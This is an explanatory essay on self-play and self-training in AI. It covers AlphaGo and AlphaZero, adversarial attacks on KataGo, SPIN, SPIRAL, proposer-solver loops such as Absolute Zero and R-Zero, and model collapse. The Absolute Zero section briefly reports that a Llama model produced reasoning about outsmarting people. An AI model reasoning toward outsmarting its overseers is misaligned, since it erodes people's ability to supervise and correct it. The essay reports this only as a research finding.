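Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described a loop for board games that they called expert iteration. It pairs a neural network, the "apprentice", with a search program, the "expert". The apprentice gives a probability to every legal move almost instantly. The expert is far slower, because it tries out thousands of continuations before recommending a move. Each round has four steps:

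1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to imitate these records.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches towards promising moves.

The expert uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates successive continuations and keeps a running average of each move's results. The search favours moves with good results so far, and adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried or that the apprentice rates highly.

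Suppose the apprentice gives a strong move a probability of only 5%, but the simulations that try it keep winning, so the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The apprentice's new target for that move is 75%. If the apprentice fitted this target and kept the proportions among the other moves, its new policy would be 1.7 nats from its old one at that position. Best-of-27 would also raise the move's probability to about 75%, but only with an exact judge of single moves, which Go and similar games lack. The search approximates such a judge by looking ahead.

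Unlike rejection sampling, the search isn't limited to what the model produces. In Anthony and colleagues' version, the search tries every legal move in the current position at least once, so a move can receive a large share of the simulations even if the apprentice would almost never have played it. Effective support therefore constrains the search much less than it does in language, where nobody can try every possible answer.

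Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. An apprentice trained on a plain search played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games. When they used this apprentice to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of games against the plain version. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. After more rounds, apprentices with no search at all comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and it was still improving when training stopped.

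### From human games to none

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo, starting from human games. The researchers trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted 57.0% of human moves. They then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy, which played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

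The original imitation network still guided the search better than the version trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore kept the imitation network for choosing which moves to explore, and used self-play games to train another network to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

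AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had developed a form of expert iteration independently. Their network started with random weights and produced both move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the result, v. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimised

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ · ln pₐ

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and πₐ is the search's probability for move a. The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to match the search's move probabilities. A new network took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one.

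AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. A larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
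| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human play, and it lost a match to Zero 89–11. The human games evidently gave Master no lasting advantage, but they may not have held it back either, since Master also relied on hand-designed inputs that Zero did not use.

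*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), again without human games. According to DeepMind (2018), the resulting program, AlphaZero, won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero and 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

### How far AlphaGo Zero moved from people

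To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games, mostly played by amateurs. They then tested how often each network's top choice matched the move a professional had played.

| Network | Professional moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days (larger network) | 51.3 |

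A network with random weights would match well under 1% of professionals' moves, so self-play at first made AlphaGo Zero play much more like people, even though it never saw a human game. Professionals already find many of the good moves that self-play discovers. The fair comparison is with 54.3%, because professionals often disagree about a position and no predictor gets close to 100%. Measured against 54.3%, the gap was only three to five points. It was smaller for the stronger program, although that program's larger network may be part of the reason.

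These figures probably understate how differently AlphaGo Zero plays. They give an obvious reply the same weight as a move that decides the game, and they don't show how much probability the network gave to the human move when its first choice was different. They also come from positions in human games, while AlphaGo Zero's own games might reach different positions.

AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of professional games better than the imitation network did. Its mean squared error was about 0.18, compared with 0.21 for the imitation network and 0.25 for calling every game even. The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its table of errors is clear. A program can evidently judge human games better than an imitator while predicting individual human moves less well.

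The opening patterns show the change in direction more clearly. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero chased captures like a human beginner. During training it discovered five joseki, standard corner sequences that professionals use. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was also common in professional play, but it later preferred a variation that people had not known. It understood ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things people learn. DeepMind reports a similar mixture in chess, where AlphaZero rediscovered common human ideas about openings, king safety and pawn structure.

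### Why the gains lasted so long

The rules of Go determine exactly who won every finished game, however strong or strange the play. The network's estimates of who is winning can be badly wrong during a game, but training keeps comparing them with real results. Even if two copies of the network make the same wrong estimate, one of them will still lose, which prevents the kind of collapse seen with majority voting.

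In self-play, the opponent also improves as the model does. Each game between equally strong players still has a winner and a loser, however good both have become, so the results still distinguish better play from worse. By contrast, a pass/fail filter on a fixed set of problems provides no further training signal once every attempt passes.

Self-play also never runs out of positions. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, and AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves partly at random to keep its games varied. Variety had also mattered for the original AlphaGo, whose winner-predicting network memorised results when Silver and colleagues trained it on human games. Its error was 0.19 on the training data but 0.37 on new games. When they trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

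A fourth reason is specific to expert iteration. The search sets an upper limit on what the network can learn in one round, so the network keeps improving only while the search plays better than the network alone. After 40 days of training, search still added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. On most tasks, language models have no equally efficient and reliable way to turn extra computing time into better training targets.

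### Cycling between strategies

A program can beat its previous version in every round without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock can learn to always play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but after three rounds the program is back where it started. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test would not detect such a cycle, because it compared each new network only with the current best.

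Playing against a pool of earlier versions, as AlphaGo did, makes such cycles less likely. Search also helps because it considers several replies to each move, so it is less likely to produce a plan that works against only one opponent. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Silver and colleagues saw no oscillation during AlphaGo Zero's training, and other researchers have argued that games like Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as players get stronger.

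### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a rock-paper-scissors relationship among strong players. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it, letting the adversary's search use KataGo's network to predict its likely replies.

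Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. They then blocked this strategy and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured.

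The ring attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the adversary that plays it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary plays poorly in general and loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Human experts can learn the attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

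Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that its own games expose. But the unusual positions this attack needs hardly ever arise in self-play, because a program that built them would lose to any opponent that handled them correctly. Even an exact result at the end of each game therefore can't correct the program's mistakes in those positions.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to counter the ring attack by starting a small share of self-play games from examples of it, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries that beat the updated KataGo.

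They also tried alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met, as long as it searched a little, but new ones kept finding variations of the attack. The table gives some of the results. "Search" is the number of simulations KataGo ran per move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

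| KataGo's defence | New attack | Search | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91 |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |

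The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. More search made the defended program harder to beat. But people find the variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had apparently learned particular examples without learning the general idea.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks still beat the program. This ruled out the original network design as the cause. They consider self-play itself a likely explanation, because an opponent with the same strengths and way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

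### SPIN, or self-play towards a human target

Self-play in language does not always lead away from human examples. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN that aims directly at them. In each round, the latest model, πₜ, answers prompts for which the developers already have human answers. The next model then trains to prefer the human answer, y, to the model's answer, y′, by minimising the average of

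ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u = λ · ln[π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)] − λ · ln[π(y′|x)/πₜ(y′|x)]

Raising the probability of y relative to y′ increases u and lowers the loss. The constant λ controls the size of the step. If h(y|x) is the distribution of human answers, Chen and colleagues prove that an exact solution satisfies

πₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ πₜ(y|x) · [h(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)]^(1/λ)

An answer becomes more likely if people give it more often than the model does, and less likely if they give it less often. When the two distributions are equal, their ratio is 1 and the model stops changing, so the human distribution is the fixed point.

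In the earlier arithmetic example, the base model solves the problem 5% of the time and people solve it 60% of the time. If λ = 2, and the model's correct answers occur in the same relative proportions as people's correct answers, and likewise for wrong answers, its success rate rises to 22%, 39% and 50% after successive rounds. A model that started at 90% would get worse, falling to 79%, 70% and 65%.

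SPIN anchors each round to the latest model, but the total distance need not keep growing. This is because the implied reward, ln[h(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)], shrinks to zero as the model approaches the human distribution.

Convergence depends on λ, however. If λ is below 0.5, exact updates overshoot by more in every round. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in most rounds. At that value, an exact update would reverse the sign of the log-ratio between model and data and multiply its size by nine. Their training probably stayed stable because it stopped well short of an exact solution.

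The target answers in the experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its creators had generated with OpenAI models rather than collected from people, so SPIN was moving a smaller model towards a stronger one. The average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 over four rounds. Another pass of ordinary imitation training on the same collection lowered it to 57.23, so comparing the target answers with the model's own answers helped.

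The gains shrank, as expected near a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues also reduced the learning rate for the last two rounds and raised λ to 5 in the last one, which would have slowed progress anyway. They acknowledge that a fixed human target limits how well the model can perform.

### SPIRAL and zero-sum language games

Whether training moves a model towards human examples depends on how the objective decides which output is better. SPIN always ranks the human answer higher, so it moves the model towards human answers even when the model's own are better. A zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, rewards whatever wins. That may bring the model closer to people while they play better than it does, but nothing in the reward keeps it close afterwards. Adding a penalty for distance from a model that imitates people, as Jacob and colleagues did in chess, combines the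 reward for winning with a pull towards human play.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker), and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and receives a reward only when the game ends. Earlier work mostly trained models on just one word-based game or on stored games, while SPIRAL trains continuously on newly played ones.

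The two sides of a game may have unequal chances of winning, so SPIRAL subtracts each role's average reward in that game from the player's reward. If the first player averages 0.3, a win in that role counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their average on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which SPIRAL used in training. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

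| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation in every case, but the gains were much smaller for the last two models, which had already received further training. Some of the base models' improvement may therefore come from abilities that other training would also have brought out. Average scores don't show whether self-play let the models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

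An improving opponent mattered here, as it does in Go. A model trained against a fixed version of Google's Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its progress on other tasks levelled off. The self-play model won between 50% and 52% of its games against its own recent versions throughout training. Training against random opponents failed completely.

After practising negotiation through self-play, the model won 33.2% of negotiation games against another Gemini model, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 46.2%. Negotiating with a copy of itself may prepare a model poorly for other opponents.

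SPIRAL's reward does not use human examples as a target, but after 400 training steps the model still reasoned in ways people would recognize. Liu and colleagues used a language model to check the trained model's work for familiar techniques, and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. The base model had presumably learned this technique from mathematicians, who have long used it.

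## Models that set their own problems

The rules of a game generate endless new positions and determine who won. Mathematics and programming have no rules that generate problems in this way, so some developers have the model write them. A proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and the proposer receives a reward for problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless for the solver. Both usually start from the same base model. The main difficulty is getting correct answers to problems that nobody has seen before.

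### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, got their answers by running code. A single model acted as both proposer and solver, and its problems were about short Python programs. Each round works as follows:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different program, with an input for it. The only example at the start is a program that returns its input unchanged.
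2. Python runs the program twice. If the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs, the problem is discarded.
3. The solver predicts the output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program that matches a description and some examples.
4. Python checks the answer. Any input that produces the right output counts, and a program must also work on examples the solver has not seen.
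5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both its proposals and its solutions.

If the solver succeeds in a share r of its n attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − r, or 0 when r is 0 or 1. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds exactly once, but the solver will usually fail every attempt at a very hard problem. For a problem with a true success rate of s, the expected reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ. This is highest when s is about 26% with eight attempts and about 4.5% with 100, so the more attempts the solver gets, the harder the proposer's problems should be.

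The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. Mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points even though every training problem was about code. Some of this improvement may come from abilities that other training would also bring out. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8% to 46.8%, but the standard instruction-tuned version already scored 46.7%.

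Training the proposer helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for problems, the ordinary model's average fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. It fell further, to 43.8%, when the proposer wrote problems without seeing earlier ones. They also found that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting people, and concluded that the method still needs human oversight.

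### R-Zero

Most subjects have no equivalent of a Python interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used the solver's agreement with itself instead. The solver answers each mathematics question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share p of the answers match that label, the proposer earns

1 − 2·|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when five answers agree and zero when all ten do. The trained proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven answers agreed.

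Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, once correctly and nine times with the same wrong answer. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter would identify the right answer, and the proposer would earn 0.9. R-Zero would treat the question as easy and discard it. If only five of the ten answers had agreed on the wrong one, R-Zero's proposer would earn the maximum reward and its solver would train on a false label. An ambiguous question can also earn the maximum if the solver reads it one way half the time and another way the other half.

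In R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base improved over three rounds from 42.6% to 49.1% on an average of seven mathematics tests. Questions from an untrained proposer brought it to 45.0%, so training the proposer contributed more than it did in Absolute Zero. Scores peaked after one round for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and after three for the 4B model, then fell with further rounds.

### How the proposer gets stuck

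Wrong labels are one possible reason for the decline, and repetitive questions are another. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare R-Zero's new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share that repeated an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%, even as R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell.

R-Zero's questions can look more varied than they are, a problem called the "diversity illusion". R-Zero penalizes similar questions only within a batch, so the proposer can reuse a question from an earlier round. The penalty also compares wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels even if both need the same calculation.

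R-Diverse stores earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. It uses a separate coding model to turn each question into a program that solves it, then measures how similar the programs are, so that it compares solution methods and not just wording. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data. The table gives average mathematics scores in percent.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
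|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse prevented the decline over five rounds, although its gains slowed. The 4B model gained about 2.7 points per round in the first three rounds and about one point per round in the last two. Without the penalty for resembling earlier questions, it finished at 49.9%. The questions also became harder. The untrained model correctly answered 47.5% of the questions from the first round and 39.0% of those from the fifth.

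Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that R-Zero's proposer became stuck between the first and second rounds, well before the scores fell. Simple measures of repeated wording barely changed, so did not detect this. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions were within the required difficulty range.

Their remedy blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, which stops it from relying on the same wording. With 25% blocked, the 8B solver averaged 43.8% on six tests after five rounds, compared with 39.4% without blocking and 38.9% before training. For the 4B model, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3% to 39.3%, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5%. The one-point gain is weak evidence of an improvement, given how much scores varied between runs.

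Blocking words does not correct wrong answers. With or without it, the share of the proposer's answers that were correct fell from 56–81% in the first round to roughly 32–39% in the last. To test variety separately, Dineen and colleagues kept only questions whose answers another model, GPT-5-mini, confirmed. A fresh 4B model trained on the more varied set averaged 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for one trained on the ordinary R-Zero set. More varied questions therefore seem to help even when the answers are reliable.

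*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured the narrowing by topic. Mishra divided about 12,500 human-written competition problems into 128 groups by similarity and assigned each model-written question to the nearest group. The base model's questions covered 89 groups, but R-Zero's covered 65. One group had 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them asked when one polynomial is divisible by another.

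Mishra's method, Prism, gives the proposer a bonus for questions in neglected groups. Its questions covered 107 groups, and accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 81.0%, against 79.6% for R-Zero. Mishra says the R-Zero results come from a new implementation, but all seven scores match those in the original R-Zero paper to two decimal places, so the two methods may not have been run under the same conditions.

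### Bringing in human material

Prism uses some human data, because people wrote the problems that define its groups. Two other methods from 2025 use human material more directly. R-Few shows the proposer a small pool of human-labelled examples, and SPICE has the proposer write questions about retrieved documents. The table gives each method's average score on the seven mathematics tests that Mishra reports, with every method starting from Qwen3-4B-Base.

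| Method | Outside material or feedback | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 45.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 49.9 |
| R-Few, 1% pool | Human-labelled examples | 48.6 |
| R-Few, 5% pool | Human-labelled examples | 49.1 |
| SPICE | Documents | 50.6 |
| Prism | Human-written problems, used to group questions | 52.5 |

R-Zero's average is higher here than the 49.1% above because its reported scores on two small competitions differ. The results for R-Few, SPICE and Absolute Zero come from published figures, so small differences mean little. SPICE's lead over R-Zero comes entirely from one competition, where SPICE scored 19.1% and R-Zero scored 9.6%.

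R-Few did no better than R-Zero in this comparison, but its main benefit may be delaying the plateau, which the table cannot show. However, it needs continued access to labelled examples and steers the proposer towards the topics people chose for those examples. SPICE needs a collection of documents instead of human-written questions, and the documents' coverage influences what the proposer asks about.

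*Dr. Zero* (2026) similarly uses a search environment to train models that look up answers. It needs no human-written training questions or answers, but the model depends on the information it can search. *J-Zero* (2026) extends proposer-solver loops to tasks without checkable answers by training a judge alongside the proposer and solver.

### The Frontier Must Grow

An interpreter can also supply answers the model would never have found. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had Qwen3-4B write Lua programs and predict each program's output four times without reasoning step by step. If any prediction was wrong, the program and its true output were added to a pool. Each round started again from the base model and trained it on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. The latest model wrote and selected the new programs.

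The interpreter supplied every answer, so the model could also learn from problems it never solved. The argument that filtering cannot expand the set of outputs a model can produce therefore does not apply.

Schröder ran the whole procedure four times and averaged the trained models' scores. The original exam consisted of 889 programs chosen because the base model had failed on them, which made the first round look better than it was. Schröder therefore wrote a new exam of 2,340 programs that were not selected by the model's answers.

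| Model | Programs in training | New exam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 8.3 |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7 |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8 |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7 |
| One round, all programs from the base model | 900 | 12.4 |
| One round, all programs from the base model | 2,100 | 14.6 |
| Base model, reasoning step by step | 0 | At least 47.3 |

Accuracy doubled over the three rounds, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 12.4 points for the gain. But the first round added almost nothing, so the follow-up failed the test Schröder had set in advance, which required every round to help.

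A single round with the same number of programs, all written and selected by the base model, achieved three-quarters of the gain from repeated rounds. The interval for the remaining 2.1-point difference includes zero (−0.2 to 4.6), and the repeated rounds also used 57% more training steps. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more verified problems, and the study does not establish that the improved model chose better problems.

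The base model did far better when it could reason step by step, so the training mainly taught it to do more without written reasoning. The experiment was also narrow, since both the training and the exam involved predicting the output of Lua programs. In other experiments, Schröder found no clear gain from similar loops on realistic coding tasks or with a 27-billion-parameter model. But the models had not run out of problems by the third round, when they still made at least one mistake on about half of their own programs.

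### On-Policy Self-Training

Sick and colleagues also did without the interpreter. Their October 2026 method, On-Policy Self-Training, starts from topic names and uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes a question with a rationale and an answer, and the student receives only the question. As the student writes a solution, training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the teacher, which has the rationale and answer. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

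The method keeps a question only if the teacher reaches the same answer when it solves the question again from scratch and when it solves a paraphrase. It also discards questions that the student already answers the same way every time. These checks can remove confusing questions, but they cannot detect a mistake that the model makes consistently.

After training on questions it wrote itself, Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, improved from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which it took without step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same generated answers raised its score only to 38.3%, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. A closely related method that used human-written questions and solutions reached 49.6%, so the model's own questions worked almost as well.

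The hints mattered, but they did not have to be correct. The score was 40.2% when the teacher saw a hint from a different question on the same topic. With the filters off and wrong answers in three-quarters of the examples, the new method still scored 40.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning fell to 33.1%, below the untrained model's score. The teacher uses the answer as context and can partly ignore it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce it.

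MMLU accuracy rose from 43.1% after three rounds to 47.7% after seven, but was 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. This is more stable than R-Zero, but the reported result uses the number of rounds that scored best on the test itself, and Sick and colleagues list deciding when to stop without labelled data as future work. Without the moving average, the final score was 38.1%.

As in Schröder's study, the model gained most on a task it could already do much better by reasoning. With reasoning allowed, Gemma's MMLU score rose only from 69.9% to 71.1%. But its score on grade-school word problems rose from 72.7% to 80.9%, so the method also improved some answers that used reasoning. Training on three subject areas together lowered its score on a harder mathematics test from 56.5% to 51.6%. Sick and colleagues say the method can only amplify what the model already knows.

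### Moving away from human problems

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty favours problems at the edge of the solver's ability, whether or not they resemble problems people already pose. The problems that Zhao and colleagues describe include familiar ones, such as finding the area of a triangle with Heron's formula, which is about two thousand years old, and manipulating strings.

R-Zero's questions moved away from the mix of problems people write, mainly because they concentrated on a few topics. This narrowing would increase the measured distance from human data, even though the polynomial questions that dominated one run were a standard type.

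People also still choose much of what these models practise. Schröder's model wrote programs about sections of the Lua manual. Sick and colleagues had their model practise topics that matched the tests, with names taken from the tests' own categories where possible.

Methods that reduce repetition do not show whether a model can find new kinds of problem. R-Diverse rewards questions that differ from the model's earlier ones, but the new questions may still be common in textbooks. Prism assigns every question to one of the 128 groups built from human problems, so if the proposer invented a new branch of mathematics, Prism would put its questions in the nearest existing group.

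## Training without a filter, and keeping human data in the mix

Without a filter, a self-training loop trains each model on a sample of the previous model's outputs. Nothing favours good outputs over bad ones, but sampling noise still changes the model.

### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

The simplest case is a Gaussian, or bell curve, defined by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose the first curve has mean 0 and variance 1. Each round draws 100 samples from the current curve and uses their mean and variance for the next one.

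Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the curve's mean, so their variance averages 99% of the curve's. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

The other 63% of the original variance becomes variance between runs. Each round also shifts the mean at random, so different runs narrow around different points. After 100 rounds, their means have a variance of 0.63. Pooling the final curves of thousands of runs would give back the original mean of 0 and variance of 1.

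Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the downward bias, and the expected variance then stays at 1 for ever. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance of each run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. A typical run is down to about 36% after 100 rounds, while ever rarer runs with a huge variance hold up the average. With n samples per round, the chance that the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is still more than a fraction ε of its original value after k rounds is at most

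(1/ε) · e^(−k/(4n − 1))

With 100 samples, the chance that it is still above a tenth of its original value falls below 5% within about 2,100 rounds. That number grows in proportion to the sample size, so a loop that draws millions of samples could run for a very long time before this effect mattered.

### Why variety falls without an average push

Huang and colleagues, whose October 2026 result on entropy was discussed earlier, show that when a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, its parameters form a martingale, meaning that their expected next value is their current value. The same is true of its output probabilities, apart from an error proportional to the square of the step size.

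Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, so its entropy is 0.69 nats. If an update is equally likely to make the split 60–40 or 40–60, the average split stays at 50–50, but entropy falls to 0.67 nats either way. A single update can raise entropy, for instance when a batch contains many rare outputs. Over many rounds, entropy falls more than it rises, as long as it curves downwards along the path of the updates.

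Huang and colleagues also reversed the training, so that each update made the sampled outputs less likely. The updates still average to zero, so they don't favour rarer outputs on average, and entropy still fell in the long run through occasional sharp drops.

A word that drops out of one round's sample is lost for good if the next model fits that sample exactly. Suresh and colleagues show that a word occurring m times in the original text survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/k). For 100 rounds, this lower bound is 1% for a word that occurred once, 63% for one that occurred 100 times, and more than 99.99% for one that occurred 1,000 times.

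Repeated training can lose detail even without sampling noise. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed a model that retrains on its own exact predictions, with a penalty that favours simple functions. Each round multiplies each component of the predictions by d/(c + d), where d is larger for simpler components and c sets the strength of the penalty. If c stayed at 1, a component with d = 9 would keep 59% of its size after five rounds, and one with d = 1 would keep 3%. A few rounds can improve the model by removing components that fit noise in the original data, but further rounds remove real structure. Unlike sampling noise, this effect consistently moves the model towards functions that the training procedure treats as simple.

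### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, and their 2024 paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made this kind of decline widely known. A model first loses rare content, which they call early collapse. By late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. They attribute collapse to finite samples, networks that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training, and argue that these errors compound with each generation.

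Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. The model was then given each 64-token block of the training text and generated the next 64 tokens, producing a synthetic data set of the same size to train the next model. Training later generations only on synthetic text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly.

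Later generations produced more text that was highly probable under the original model, but also some that the original model would almost never have produced. Beam search, the method that generated the text, may have contributed to the first change. It favours highly probable continuations, so it pushes every round towards common text, much as a low sampling temperature does. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the decline comes from sampling noise alone.

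### Adding to the human data instead of replacing it

The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers rarely throw away their human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods, replacing the training data in each round and adding to it.

Their theory covers linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of d features to T data points. The first model trains on human data and has an expected error of

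E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. Each model then generates a new batch of T labels, with fresh noise of the same size, for the next model. If each batch replaces the last, every round's noise adds to the error in full, and the error after n rounds is n·E₁. If the batches accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error, so the total is

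E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This never exceeds E₁ · π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first model's error. The table compares these cases with two others, with errors given as multiples of E₁ and T assumed to be much larger than d.

| Training data in round n | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| Synthetic data only, n times as much | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | No limit |
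| Human data and all synthetic batches so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Human data only, n times as much | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

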